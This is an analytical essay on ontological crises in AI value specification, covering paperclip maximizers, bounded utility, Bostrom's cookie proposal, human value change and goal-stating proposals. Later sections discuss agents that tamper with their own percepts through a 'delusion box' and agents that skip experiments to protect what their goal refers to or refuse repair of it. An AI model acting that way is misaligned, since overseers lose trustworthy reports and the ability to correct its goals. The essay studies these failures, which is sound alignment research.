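The machine therefore switches to making hidden-sector clips, and it would do the same if the wide reading, on which those clips count, had a probability of only one in a million. It may assign a probability of 99 per cent to the third premise and still behave almost as if that premise were false. Its goal hasn't changed, though, and it would go back to making ordinary paperclips if the designers told it that hidden-sector clips didn't count.

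A common reply is that utility should have an upper limit. Suppose the utility of N paperclips is

U(N) = N / (N + 1000),

which rises with every paperclip but never reaches 1. Staying now scores 0.5. Turning scores almost 0.01 from the wide reading, plus 0.99 × 200/1200 from the narrow one, which comes to about 0.175. The machine stays, and it would turn only if it gave the wide reading a probability above 40 per cent. With a limit of 1, a reading that has a 1 per cent probability can't contribute more than 0.01 to any plan, however many clips it covers.

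How well this works depends on where the utility levels off. If we replace the 1,000 in the formula with a billion, staying scores about 0.000001 and turning about 0.005, so the machine turns again.

Even with the original formula, the machine would spend some energy in the hidden sector if it could divide its energy freely. One unit spent there would make 1.25 million clips and leave enough energy for 999 ordinary ones. That plan scores about 0.505, slightly more than staying, and the best plan spends less than one unit in the hidden sector. The limit therefore prevents a small doubt from dominating the agent's behaviour, but the doubt still has some effect.

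If the hidden sector already contained a billion clips, the wide reading would give nearly the same score to every plan, so the narrow reading would determine almost everything the machine did. But if the familiar world already contained an enormous number of ordinary paperclips, making more would hardly raise the score, and the machine might act mainly on improbable theories in which there were very few paperclips.

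Limiting utility also has a drawback unrelated to ontology. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, argue that any way of ranking uncertain prospects must have one of three unattractive features. A reckless theory recommends giving up a sure thing for a tiny chance of something enormously better. A timid theory permits an agent to pass up a gain of any size to avoid a small increase in risk. The third kind of theory allows A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. The machine that counts paperclips without limit is reckless, and the machine with the formula above is timid. A guaranteed million paperclips scores just over 0.999, so the timid machine would not exchange them for a 99.8 per cent chance of any larger number.

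### Why the two readings need a common scale

All these calculations add up scores from two readings of the goal, which is harder to justify than it looks. An agent certain of the narrow reading would stay, and one certain of the wide reading would turn. To compromise between the readings, an agent has to know how much a gain on one matters compared with a gain on the other, and the probabilities don't provide this.

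Dividing every utility on the wide reading by a million doesn't change the choices of an agent certain of that reading, because the unit of a utility function is arbitrary. But if the agent is unsure which reading is right, the division can change which plan has the higher expected utility.

| Scale | Stay | Turn |
|---|---|---|
| One paperclip is worth 1 on both readings | 1,000 | 10,000,200 |
| The same, with the wide reading divided by a million | 990 | 208 |
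| Each reading runs from 0 for no clips to 1 for the best plan | 0.99 | 0.21 |
| N/(N + 1000) on both readings | 0.5 | 0.175 |

The first scale uses an ordinary paperclip as the common unit, which is possible because both readings count ordinary paperclips. This scale is right if the designers wanted each paperclip just as much on either reading. If they instead wanted to fill the available world with paperclips, the third scale would be closer to their intention, because a single ordinary paperclip would be a much smaller part of what they wanted if that world had room for a billion others.

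An agent that is unsure only about the world doesn't have this problem. If it doesn't know how much ore a mountain contains, it can compare all its plans by the number of paperclips they would produce, because the same utility function applies however much ore there is.

In *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, Bostrom (2014) recommends sometimes combining different readings of an ambiguous value. Suppose designers believe that the world's value depends on how many duck-like things it contains, but don't know whether "duck-like" means walking like a duck or quacking like one. If they choose one meaning at random, there is a 50 per cent chance that the machine will fill the world with things of no value. If they reward both, the machine may find a structure that does nearly as well on each count as one designed for that count alone, though Bostrom expects that this structure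 probably wouldn't be a duck. It would be better still to tell the machine to find out what "duck-like" really means and value that, but this may be too difficult to program.

The paperclip maximizer with limited utility made a similar compromise when it spent one unit on hidden-sector clips, giving up one ordinary paperclip for more than a million objects that might also count. Such a compromise is attractive when one reading takes few resources to satisfy, because the exact scale then matters less. If the readings require very different plans, the scale can determine the result. In such cases, Arbital recommends that the agent ask its programmers which reading is right instead of maximizing a weighted mixture.

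### Gliders on a laptop

Designers can also write a utility function that covers hidden-sector objects from the start, without knowing that such objects exist. A multiversal utility function is meant to apply to any universe that an infinite sequence of bits can describe. A simple version uses the Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells that change according to fixed rules. A glider is a small pattern that travels across the grid. Imagine an agent that lives in the grid and wants gliders. It gives each history of the part of the grid it can affect the score

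Σ βᵗ × (number of gliders at step *t*),

where β is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later gliders count for less.

To apply this goal to other universes, the designers choose a code that pairs a sequence of bits with every possible history of the grid, including histories that break the rules of the game. The agent can then decode the description of any universe as if it described a grid. It counts the gliders in the parts that follow the rules and subtracts a penalty for the cells that break them.

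The agent averages these scores over all sequences, weighting each by the Solomonoff measure. A sequence's weight is the probability that a universal computer would print it when running random bits as its program. A program of *k* bits has a probability of 2⁻ᵏ, so sequences that short programs can produce have the most weight.

Suppose somebody in our universe runs the Game of Life on a laptop. A program could simulate our physics, find the laptop and print the state of the game's cells in the agent's code. If the instructions for finding and printing the cells take *k* bits, this program has roughly 2⁻ᵏ times the weight of one that only simulates our physics. The agent therefore gives some value to the gliders on the laptop, although its goal doesn't mention laptops or atoms.

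The weighting keeps it from finding gliders everywhere. One could decode random noise as a grid full of gliders, but the instructions would generally be about as long as a description of the gliders themselves. Needing 1,000 extra bits reduces a decoding's weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰, which makes it negligible.

One could replace the Game of Life with the picture of the world people acquire in childhood, which is mostly about people, their feelings and their relationships. An agent with the resulting utility function would value biological humans. It would also value software that reproduced a human brain, because a fairly short program could find a person in it.

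For such an agent, the third premise is false whenever a hidden sector contains something easy to decode into a familiar concept. To illustrate roughly, suppose *N* gliders that need *k* extra bits to decode count as *N*/2ᵏ ordinary ones. A billion hidden-sector gliders would then count as about 954 ordinary gliders if they needed 20 extra bits, and as almost a million if they needed 10. The agent's utility function already assigned them this value before the agent knew they existed, as with the machine that values living things wherever they are.

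The length of the decoding also sets a scale for comparing different kinds of glider, but it is unclear why anyone should accept that scale. The scale depends on the designers' code and on their choice of universal computer. Choosing a different computer can change the weights by a factor of up to about 2ᴷ, where K is the length of the program that translates between the two computers. The choice matters less in prediction, because a poor one leads to at most about K mistakes before the evidence corrects it, whereas evidence can't correct a utility function in the same way.

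A critic of the proposal pointed out that designers could choose a code that made the agent do almost any silly thing. The proposal's author replied that designers could already do this by choosing an equally complicated universal computer. The reply seems right, but it shows only that the code adds no new kind of arbitrariness.

The measure also favours places and times that are easy to specify. For example, gliders at a step whose number is an exact power of ten would count for more than gliders at a typical step with a similar number, which seems an odd thing to care about. Some penalty for remoteness may be necessary, because without one, the many minds formed briefly by random fluctuations in a large enough universe would outweigh everyone else. But this doesn't show that the penalty should depend on simplicity.

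### A cookie in every Hubble volume

Bostrom proposes that designers give a machine values that depend on things beyond its reach, as a fallback in case nobody finds a way to program good values into a superintelligent machine. Distant civilizations may have built superintelligent machines too, and some of those might care about beings like us. He therefore wants our machine to have a reason to do what those machines would like.

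Bostrom's method relies on "value porosity". A porous value concerns a large region of the world, but doing everything possible locally to satisfy it takes very few resources. An example is the goal of having at least one "cookie", a small structure such as a particular one-megabyte file, in every Hubble volume, which is roughly the part of the universe observable from one place. Bostrom favours a data file partly because programmers may be able to define one without assuming much about what the world is made of.

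Our machine could make a local cookie with very few resources, but it would need distant machines to make the rest. They would have a reason to do so if they predicted that our machine would serve some of their goals in return. Bostrom calls this acausal trade. The machines never communicate, and each acts on what it expects the others to do.

He combines the porous value with the machine's main goal. If U₁ is the utility from the main goal and isn't negative, the total is

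U = U₁ × (1 + γU₂) + εU₂.

Here U₂ measures success with cookies on a scale from 0 to 1, and γ controls how much cookies matter. The tiny number ε makes cookies count even when U₁ is zero. With γ at 0.1, cookies can increase the value of the main goal by at most 10 per cent. The designers choose γ, so the machine doesn't have to work out how the two goals compare.

They also have to choose what U₂ measures. If U₂ is the share of Hubble volumes that contain a cookie, and only one volume in 10²⁰⁰ contains a superintelligent machine, all those machines together could raise U₂ by at most 10⁻²⁰⁰. Our machine would have almost no reason to trade. Bostrom considers using the share of superintelligent machines that make a cookie instead. But a distant machine could then gain influence by copying itself, so he suggests counting only machines that arose independently.

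Suppose the designers fail to specify a good main goal, and the machine maximizes paperclips and controls 10¹¹ galaxies. Bostrom calculates that, with γ at 0.1, it would give up as many as a billion galaxies to raise U₂ by one percentage point. But if paperclips increase in proportion to galaxies, his formula gives about a hundred million, because raising U₂ from 0 to 0.01 multiplies U₁ by only 1.001.

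He then assumes that the distant machines capture 1 per cent of the gains from trade, that 1 per cent of them have any values friendly to humans, and that those values have 1 per cent of the influence within that group. By his figures, a thousand galaxies would go to human benefit, but the corrected figure is a hundred. That would still be an enormous amount for a paperclip maximizer to set aside for people.

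If the machine later became convinced that suitable trading partners existed, it might start giving away galaxies, but the weight of cookies in its utility function would not have changed.

### Spending the universe on physics

New physics can also take over an agent's behaviour without revealing anything the agent values for its own sake. In one short story, a machine with roughly utilitarian values notices a few strange edge cases in physics and sees a slim chance of expanding far beyond the known universe. It then uses all the universe's resources to improve its model of fundamental physics.

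The paperclip maximizer could do the same. Suppose that physics research using all 1,000 units of energy has a one-in-a-million chance of opening up enough space and energy for a trillion paperclips. The expected number of paperclips is a million, so a machine whose utility equals the number of paperclips spends all its energy on the research. If its utility is instead N/(N + 1000), where N is the number of paperclips, the research has an expected utility of at most 0.000001, so the machine makes paperclips.

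This resembles the gamble on hidden-sector clips, but here the agent is unsure about the world, not about what its goal covers. Both plans produce paperclips in the ordinary sense, so the agent doesn't need to compare two readings of its goal. Someone who finds the choice foolish has to object to unlimited utility or to how much weight expected utility gives tiny probabilities.

The research could also change the machine's attitude to risk. Suppose half of the universe's resources would give it 80 per cent of the chance of success that it would have with all of them. It would prefer to keep half for certain rather than toss a coin for everything or nothing, since the toss would give it only 50 per cent of that chance. If it could only make paperclips, each using the same amount of resources, and there were no limit on their utility, it would be indifferent. The machine would still want only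 paperclips, but the diminishing returns to research would make it more cautious.

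## What people do when their picture of the world changes

People have changed their theories of physics several times and still care about their friends. Wei Dai reads both de Blanc and Yudkowsky as suggesting that if people can already rebind their values, engineers might study how they do it and build the same procedure into a machine. In Yudkowsky's example, people learned that brains consist of neurons but kept their intuitive grasp of what it means for someone to be happy. A participant in another online discussion pointed out that physics students don't usually change their taste in art after a first course in quantum mechanics.

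### The robot that collected spare change

In *Ontological crisis in humans*, Dai doubts that people have any general method for adapting their values to a new picture of the world. Dai explains why by imagining a robot that finds loose coins around its owner's house. The robot's utility function takes everyday objects as input, so its program crashes when a prankster "upgrades" its model of the world to particle physics.

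Dai argues that people can learn physics without their values breaking down because they never replace their everyday picture of the world. That picture contains a self, other people and inert matter, and it treats pain almost as a label attached to a person. People keep the values that depend on it and add some rules about when to use the new formulas. An engineer, for example, can calculate how a transistor behaves without ever deciding which movements of particles constitute pain.

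If that is right, the physics student hasn't translated anything. She uses quantum mechanics for her coursework and still thinks about paintings in the same terms as before. Her tastes would stay the same whether or not she could rebind them, so their stability is poor evidence that she can.

Cases where the everyday picture gives no answer are a better test, and people do much worse on them. They disagree about when a fetus begins to feel pain that matters morally, and about which animals feel such pain. Dai expects more trouble if people can one day run copies of their minds on computers. Someone who believes in one vote per person would have to decide whether a woman with a thousand copies has one vote or a thousand. Bayesian Investor observes in *Ontological Crises* (2018) that writers on the subject usually choose examples where it seems fairly obvious what humans would want. That habit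 probably makes people look better at solving these crises than they are.

Dai suggests that some crises may have no solution. Many people dislike moral arbitrariness, so they would accept only a principled way of translating their values. But evolution put their everyday picture of the world together piecemeal, and there may be no principled way to translate it.

### Discarding one value at a time

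Someone who tries to rebind her values to physics may lose some of them. *Beware Selective Nihilism* (Dai, 2012) describes a teleporter that destroys a traveller's body while scanning it and builds a copy elsewhere. Most people would hesitate to step in, which suggests that they value physical continuity. Yudkowsky had argued from quantum mechanics that particles have no individual identity, so it makes no sense to worry about whether the copy consists of the same ones. Dai objected that pain and happiness don't appear in fundamental physics either. A person who stops valuing continuity because it is absent from physics, but still values happiness, is applying that standard selectively, perhaps without noticing.

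Tyrrell McAllister, another participant, thought pain differed from particle identity, because pain may turn out to be some complicated arrangement of particles, whereas the identity of a particle corresponds to nothing. Dai accepted that particles have no identity but thought Yudkowsky had skipped a step, because physical continuity might make sense in some other way. He argued that people nearly always agree about which of tomorrow's objects continue which of today's, so they must be using some criterion, even if nobody can state it.

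Yudkowsky replied that he still cared about continuity but now located it in patterns and causes instead of particles, which would make the change a translation. Dai suspected that people value both physical and psychological continuity, and that such a translation keeps only the psychological kind.

Intuitions about the teleporter are hard to interpret. One commenter noted that characters in *Star Trek* use it without alarm, which might mean that people never cared about physical continuity. Carl Shulman replied that the teleporter looks like instant travel on screen, and he thought viewers would react very differently if they watched it slowly burn the original to ashes and then grow a copy in a vat.

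Another commenter defended treating pain and continuity differently by pointing out that a hot iron hurts, while the gradual replacement of the atoms in your hand feels like nothing. This argument works only for someone who already believes that nothing matters except experience, and quantum mechanics doesn't establish that.

Dai recommends keeping every apparent value until people understand ontological crises better, because people who live without a value for long enough may lose it permanently. If the value turns out to be confused, the cautious traveller will have taken the train for years for no good reason. But she can still change her mind, while someone who no longer cares about continuity has no motive to start caring again.

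The danger here, unlike in the paperclip example, is that an old object loses value, not that a new one gains it. The loss may come from a mistake about what the value referred to, and an agent can make that mistake even if it judges every change by its present values.

### Minds that survive by drifting

The writer William Gillis agrees that people come through ontological crises. In *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises* (2016), he argues that they do so because their values are loose enough to change, a conclusion that neither Dai nor Yudkowsky would welcome.

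On his account, no single utility function governs a person at all times. When she makes a disturbing discovery, many slightly different versions of her respond to it, such as the one who has just got out of bed, the one with low blood sugar, and the one who has been imagining a friend's point of view. Each works through the discovery using whatever desires still make sense to it. Some versions cope better than others, and they later merge. Because they all run on the same network of neurons, associations formed by one spread to the rest. The person stays sane, but her values may change slightly.

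Gillis thinks this may be the only way around ontological crises. If so, any mind capable of pioneering science must be open to changes in its values. A machine rigid enough to keep maximizing paperclips would then be unable to revise its concepts deeply enough to understand people or exploit an unexpected discovery, so it could become dangerous only after its goal had drifted away from paperclips.

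Gillis is arguing against the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. He replies that a combination can be possible without being stable or likely. In *Nihilism*, an essay on the Anarchist Library site, he gives more ways that thinking changes values. People discover that two of their desires are incompatible, or that something they valued is an arbitrary cluster of things with nothing in common. Someone who learned to flip a neural switch between pleasure and pain might find that they have no deeper preference for either.

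The range of values that agents hold could narrow even without all minds ending up alike. Suppose a value has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each major revision of an agent's concepts. Its chance of surviving ten revisions is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. A value that fits almost any picture of the world, with a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving each revision, has about a 99 per cent chance of surviving all ten. Agents that have learned a great deal would then mostly hold values of the second kind.

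Defenders of the orthogonality thesis can accept this calculation, because the thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. They can also deny that the survival rate is the same for every agent. An agent that wants its goal to survive will take care over each revision, and may succeed more often than a person who isn't trying. Many people who worry about AI think preserving a goal through revisions is difficult, but that doesn't make it impossible.

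Dai's description of human beings is also a problem for Gillis. If people do physics with one model and keep their values in another, an agent can accommodate a discovery without its values drifting. A machine could calculate with quantum fields and go on counting paperclips in a cruder model, at least until it met something the cruder model couldn't classify.

More speculatively, Gillis suggests that the drift may draw minds toward keeping as many future options open as possible. But options are useful for almost any goal, so machines with quite different goals would all seek them, and an observer could easily mistake this for shared values. Gillis himself acknowledges that a paperclip maximizer might drift into something "weirdly alien".

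His account allows for replacement. If values and beliefs share the same circuits, a mind might come to value hidden-sector objects without ever judging that it should.

### Telling people that they have no free will

Psychologists have tried to measure what happens when people come to doubt an important concept. Many people think responsibility depends on free will, so researchers weaken participants' belief in free will and see whether their behavior changes.

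Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler published the first such experiments in 2008. In one, some participants read a passage by the biologist Francis Crick arguing against free will, and others read a passage from the same book that didn't mention it. In another, participants read and thought about statements for or against free will. In both, the people who read the case against free will believed in free will less afterwards and were more willing to cheat on a test. They also paid themselves improbably large sums, according to the summary in *Priming determinist beliefs diminishes implicit (but not explicit) components of self-agency*. A later study by Roy Baumeister and colleagues found that a similar manipulation made people more aggressive and less helpful.

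Other teams had trouble repeating these results. *Manipulating belief in free will and its downstream consequences* (Genschow, Cracco and colleagues, including Schooler, 2022) combined 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished. The manipulations reduced belief in free will and increased belief in determinism, but the researchers found no evidence that they affected behaviour.

The change in belief was small, so these results are only weak evidence that moral values survive the loss of belief in free will. In one failed replication, *Are post-error adjustments influenced by beliefs in free will?*, the Crick passage shifted scores on the various belief scales by between 0.20 and 0.33 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the control passage will have a stronger belief than a randomly chosen reader of the Crick passage 56 to 59 per cent of the time, compared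 with 50 per cent if the passage had no effect. The experimenters also measured how much people slow down after making an error in a reaction-time task, and the passage had no effect on this.

If one reader in ten lost the belief and then cheated one standard deviation more than before, the group's average would rise by only 0.1 standard deviations. A single experiment would need about 1,570 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that rise. Genschow's team had earlier pooled nine of its own experiments, which had 625 participants in total, or about 69 each. Even a meta-analysis that combines many small experiments can't reveal the effect of losing a belief if hardly anybody lost it.

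Genschow, Protzko and Braem, in *Does reading an anti-free will text affect beliefs related to free will*, note that earlier work had also not established whether the effect on belief outlasts a single session. And many people are compatibilists, who think that a person can be free even if earlier causes determine everything she does, so determinism wouldn't deprive them of anything they valued.

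Belief in dualism, the view that mind and body are separate things, may be a better subject for such experiments because it is more plainly a belief about what exists. *It Is Belief in Dualism, and Not Free Will* found that this belief was the best predictor of helping, but that correlation doesn't show what committed dualists would do after changing their minds.

### What former believers keep

Leaving a religion changes a person's picture of the world more than reading a page of Crick does. It is LessWrong's example of an ontological crisis in people, but Dai considers it a mild one. One can think of a world of people and matter as a world of gods, people and matter with the number of gods set to zero. These two worlds aren't very different from each other, but both are very different from a world of particles.

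Even so, a small change in what a person believes exists can greatly change how they act. Imagine a believer who always chooses the action least likely to displease God, and considers her other preferences only when the risks are exactly equal. Exact ties are very rare, so those preferences affect almost none of her choices. If she stops believing in God, all her choices will depend on them. She already had these preferences, but neither she nor anyone else has seen how she would act on them.

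Thane Ruthenis denies that losing faith changes a person's values. He compares the believer to a child who comes home expecting cake and learns that his mother was too busy to bake one. The child still likes cake, but there is less of it than he thought. Others replied that God is unlike the cake, because many believers think other things are good only because God exists or commands them. Ruthenis answered that anything a person values only because God says so was instrumental from the start. He had also suggested that one might define values as whatever survives a change of ontology. With that definition, his claim would no longer predict anything, because nothing a former believer did could count against it.

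*Religious residue*, by the psychologist Daryl Van Tongeren and his colleagues, compared currently religious, formerly religious and never religious people in nationally representative samples from the United States, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Hong Kong. The formerly religious tended to fall between the other two groups in their moral attitudes, personal values and consumer behaviour. Van Tongeren calls this a "psychological middle ground", the Templeton Foundation reports.

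A related study, *The values of religious nones, dones, and sacralized Americans* (2021), examined Americans' values. In ChurchLeaders' *Done With Religion?*, the researchers say their data followed participants from adolescence to their mid-to-late twenties. Those who stayed religious gave the most support to security, conformity and tradition, those who had left gave less, and those who had never been religious gave the least, with all these differences statistically significant. Former believers and the never religious did not differ significantly in their support for benevolence.

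Former believers seem to keep part of what religion taught them, such as valuing conformity and tradition, after losing the belief that originally justified it. An ideally rational agent that valued conformity and tradition only as a means of pleasing God would have dropped them along with the belief. Either former believers valued these things as ends in themselves, or people are slow to revise their instrumental values.

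Comparisons between groups leave other explanations open. People who later left may have cared less about tradition to begin with, which would also put them in the middle. Similarly, participants who had become religious valued security even more than lifelong believers did, but the University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *'Residue effect'* reports that the researchers couldn't tell whether these people learned to value security in their new group or joined because they already valued it. Emma Young, a writer for the British Psychological Society, raises a similar doubt about data showing that former believers often keep volunteering, since being a volunteer can be part of someone's identity whether or not they are religious.

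People who leave a religion may also keep some of their old beliefs about what exists. They can stop identifying with a church without becoming atheists. *To Hell With the Devil* (Van Tongeren, Brady and colleagues, 2024) studies negative religious beliefs that persist after people leave. A woman who is still a little afraid of hell hasn't fully changed her picture of the world, so her behavior can't show what would happen if she had.

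### Microbes, galaxies and abstract mathematics

The evidence so far concerns whether people lose their old values. People also seem to come to value newly discovered objects, which is an apparent counterexample to the claim that agents don't. Some biologists devote their lives to bacteria, which nobody had seen before the 1670s. Many people think it wonderful that there are so many galaxies, though astronomers showed only in the 1920s that there are any beyond our own. Some mathematicians care deeply about structures that no one had defined two centuries ago.

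Of these examples, faint galaxies come closest to a hidden sector, because people couldn't detect them without a telescope and still can't affect them, though even they aren't an exact match. The others fit less well. Bacteria made people ill long before anyone knew they existed, and abstract structures aren't part of the physical world.

The simplest explanation is that people extended feelings they already had. Their ancestors enjoyed beautiful things, felt awe at the night sky and liked solving puzzles. Curiosity is a desire to learn about unfamiliar things, so a curious person has a reason to value studying a hidden sector even before she discovers it, whereas a paperclip maximizer would study it only in the hope of making more paperclips.

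The other possibility is that people acquired new terminal values, which is hard to test. Suppose a woman gives up her holidays to protect a colony of bacteria on Mars that nobody will ever study. She expects nothing in return, so she doesn't value the bacteria as a means. But she may always have cared about living things wherever they are, in which case this is extension. It would help to know what could end her concern. If she lost interest when chemists showed that the colony was only an odd mineral reaction, her concern depended on its being alive. If she kept giving up her holidays for something she considered neither alive, beautiful, nor interesting, replacement would be the better description.

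Discovery alone isn't enough to produce such devotion. Most schoolchildren learn about bacteria, but very few come to love them. Those who do have usually worked with them for years, perhaps at first to cure a disease. Gillis recalls an anarchist's warning that people's strategies usually turn into ends in themselves. This may be how humans most often acquire new terminal values, but people can come to value old cars this way as easily as anything science has revealed.

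Extension therefore explains most of the historical cases at least as well as replacement does, without assuming that the discovery created a new value. But this doesn't rule out replacement, because "beauty" and "curiosity" are vague enough to cover almost anything a person might come to like.

Human behavior is only weak evidence about how an agent with a fixed utility function would act. The argument for goal preservation covers only changes that an agent considers. A bacteriologist who comes to love bacteria through long habit never considered that change, so she isn't a counterexample. A former believer who goes on giving to charity doesn't confirm the argument either, since habit, upbringing and her friends' expectations could all keep her giving without any judgment on her part, and a machine might have none of these. But people do show that a mind can be intelligent enough to discover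 quantum mechanics without having a fixed utility function, so one can't assume that every capable agent will satisfy the argument's premises.

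## Ways to state a goal that survives a change of model

Loosely defined goals may help people through such discoveries, but engineers who want an artificial agent to keep its goal have to state it, before they switch the agent on, in a form that will still apply to models nobody has thought of yet. De Blanc's maps are one attempt. Other proposals make the utility function depend less on any particular model by changing what it refers to.

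Two discoveries are useful tests of a proposal for stating a goal. In the first, a diamond maximizer gains access to a hidden sector that contains diamond made of ordinary carbon. Designers who wanted as much diamond as possible would presumably want the agent to count that diamond too. In the second, the agent learns about neutrons, which raises the question of whether diamond made of carbon-14 counts. This question has no obvious answer, so it tests whether somebody gets to decide under the proposal or the answer is an accident of how the goal was stated.

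### Rewarding what the sensors report

A utility function defined only on percepts survives any ontology shift, but the agent may fake its percepts. *Model-based Utility Functions* reports that Ring and Orseau made this worry more precise by imagining a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent replace its incoming percepts with any others it chooses.

Let *p* be the agent's probability that such a box exists, and let *r* be the average reward it expects from honest work, where the highest possible reward is 1. Using the box is worth at least *p*, since a working box delivers a reward of 1 every time. Leaving it alone is worth at most *rp* + (1 − *p*). The agent therefore prefers to use the box whenever *p* is above 1/(2 − *r*). If honest work earns 0.9, the agent will use the box once it is more than about 91 per cent sure that the box exists, and it can become almost certain by exploring.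 Ring and Orseau argued, without complete proofs, that agents that want to reach a particular percept or to predict their percepts correctly would also use the box. An agent that wants only knowledge is an exception, because it learns nothing from a percept it wrote itself.

An agent that wants pictures of diamonds values a carbon-14 diamond as much as any other because they look the same. It places no value on diamond in the hidden sector until a camera points at it, and even then a forged picture would be just as good.

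### Keeping the old concepts for evaluation

A participant in an online discussion suggested anchoring an agent permanently to its first ontology. The agent could build whatever models it needed for prediction, but could assign value only in terms of the concepts it started with. The participant thought humans already work this way, which fits Dai's account of why learning physics doesn't upset people's values.

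AIXI-atomic is stricter because it has to use classical atoms for its predictions too. An agent that used them only for evaluation could believe in quarks. But it would need a function that maps each state of its physical model to a state of the old atomic model, and somebody would have to supply that function for every new physical model.

Sometimes an old concept has no single counterpart in the new ontology. Suppose the first ontology has one universal clock and the goal is to maximize the years that people spend happy. After the agent discovers relativity, it has to choose whose clock to use. People on a ship moving at 60 per cent of the speed of light age 80 years while 100 years pass on their home planet. If the agent counts years by the planet's clock, and people live for 80 years of their own time, it has a reason to put happy people on fast ships. If it counts by people's own clocks,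 and the planet's sun will destroy everyone in 100 years, it has a reason to forbid space travel.

Such a function can also distort an agent's beliefs if the agent prefers hypotheses with short descriptions. Once a hypothesis includes a rule for finding paperclips in the physics, it takes few extra bits to add that a constant of nature doubles when every paperclip is red. This law would be enormously complicated in purely physical terms, and a physicist would ignore it. The agent might take it seriously because the hypothesis already defines paperclips.

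Arbital advises designers not to assume that they know the fundamental ontology, since people have known about quantum fields for less than a century. If a design would fail badly without that assumption, designers should at least mark the assumption prominently. The anchored concepts don't have to describe the lowest level. Most new models leave some levels of the old one intact. For example, quantum mechanics changed chemists' explanations of bonds far more than their list of elements. Arbital suggests that programmers who can read each update quickly enough might translate the goal into the new model themselves, especially if the AI only carries out orders and doesn't rewrite itself.

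In an ontology of chemical elements, carbon-14 is carbon, so the agent counts it in full. The designers decided this when they chose that level of description, perhaps before anyone knew about neutrons. Whether the agent counts the diamond in the hidden sector depends on how its old model represents location. If the model lists atoms wherever they are, the translation adds the new ones to the list, but if it maps only known space, the new atoms have no place on the map and the translation omits them.

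### Matching a description to a learned model

Bill Hibbard's proposal in *Model-based Utility Functions* is to write a description into the utility function and let the agent look for whatever fits it. The agent first learns a model from its history *h* of actions and percepts. It adopts the model *q* with the highest value of P(*h* | *q*) × 2^(−|*q*|), where |*q*| is the length of the model in bits, so it balances accuracy against simplicity. It then finds the part of *q* that matches the description and computes

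U(*h*) = Σ P(*z* | *h*, *q*) × U(*h*, *z*),

where *z* runs over the possible histories of the model's hidden states.

Hibbard compares this to caring about his dogs. When he can't see or hear them, he believes, based on his model of the house, that they are resting in the kitchen, and concludes that they are reasonably happy. A film on television deceives his eyes, but he uses it to update his model of a make-believe world, which matters to him in a different way.

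His worked example has three yes-or-no variables, *s*, *r* and *v*. At each step, *r* takes the previous value of *s*, and *v* takes the previous value of *r*. The new *s* is "yes" if exactly one of *r* and *v* was "yes", except that the result is reversed 1 per cent of the time. The agent can see *s* and *v* but not *r*. Its goal is to make one of its own actions equal "the environment variable that is not observed".

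The two readings usually repeat a sequence seven steps long. Two yes-or-no variables have only four combinations, too few to track a position in that sequence, so the agent has to infer a third variable. Hibbard checked 1,458 similarly short sets of rules by computer, and only the true rules and a version with two terms in reverse order reproduced the sequence. The description therefore matches exactly one thing in the learned model, although the agent has never seen it.

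This agent can overwrite its own readings, but it has a reason not to. The current *r* is always the previous *s*, so an agent that keeps watching can get its answer right every time. If it blinds itself, the accuracy of its guesses slowly falls towards chance. In a second example, the agent has to predict a variable that keeps its value for four steps and is then drawn at random. It scores 0.875 on average if it watches, compared with 0.5 if it deludes itself. This protection against self-delusion depends on the world being somewhat unpredictable. In a perfectly regular world, an agent with an accurate model can predict without watching, so its utility function gives it no reason to keep watching.

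Hibbard acknowledges that the match can fail if there is no unobserved variable or more than one. If the readings had repeated every four steps, with each pair determining the next, two variables would have been enough and nothing would have matched the description. If the sequence had been longer than eight steps, the agent would have needed at least four variables, and at least two of them would have matched. Hibbard says that an agent without a match may fail or may keep learning to try to find one. He gives no rule for choosing among several matches. He expects people who design agents for the physical world to know enough about it to write descriptions that work.

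That is a reasonable hope for the agent's first model, but either failure can also occur years later. "Carbon" matches one item in a model of classical atoms. In a model with neutrons, it could match carbon-12 or every nucleus with six protons, and Hibbard's method gives no way to choose between them. The hidden sector is easier to handle, because a description of a kind of crystal fits the crystals there as soon as they enter the model, although "the hard, clear stones in this laboratory" would never fit them.

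The design does avoid one problem with AIXI-atomic, which would refuse any repair of its goal. Hibbard proves that his agent won't choose to change its utility function, assuming that it makes only changes that strictly improve its prospects and that nothing else can read or alter its program. The agent evaluates changes to its goal by predicting their consequences, but it learns its model by checking how well each candidate fits its history. When it adopts a better model, the description is matched to something in that model without the agent having to approve the new match.

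The agent may still try to influence what it learns. Suppose it scores each possible future by the model it would have by then, and it expects an experiment to change which mineral matches its goal, from one it can make by the tonne to one it can make only by the gram. It then has a reason to skip the experiment. Arbital calls for a design that treats what the goal refers to as a fact about the past, so that the agent can't gain anything by changing it.

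### Models with categories that designers can read

Hibbard assumes that some program can find the matching structure, but AIXI's hypotheses are arbitrary programs and may be unreadable. Arbital suggests restricting an agent to models written in a language whose categories people know how to look up. The restricted models could still account for any sequence of percepts a program can produce.

Arbital's example of such a language is the dynamic Bayesian network, a set of variables with arrows showing which ones influence which from one moment to the next. In such a network, one can ask what caused a picture of a diamond, a question with no clear meaning for an arbitrary program. But the best network might still be one that simulates some other, unreadable program. The hope is that in a richer language, the simplest accurate model would already contain diamond as its own category, perhaps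 number 803,844 on a long list, and designers would only need a way to find it.

Programmers could identify the object of a goal by description. Arbital's example describes a carbon atom as a thing made of six smaller things of one kind, near six of a second kind and six of a third, and bound to four similar things in a tetrahedron by sharing things of the first kind. A program could search for this pattern again after every change of model, wherever the category had moved in the model's list of categories.

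The sample shows how easily a description can settle a borderline case. The six things of the third sort are evidently neutrons, and carbon-14 has eight, so an agent that applied the description literally would give carbon-14 diamond no value. The description would also exclude carbon-13, which has seven neutrons and makes up about one carbon atom in ninety. An atom in an ordinary diamond would count only if it and its four neighbours were all carbon-12, so about 5 per cent would not, which nobody would have intended. The description does include the diamond in the hidden sector, because it doesn't specify where the atoms are.

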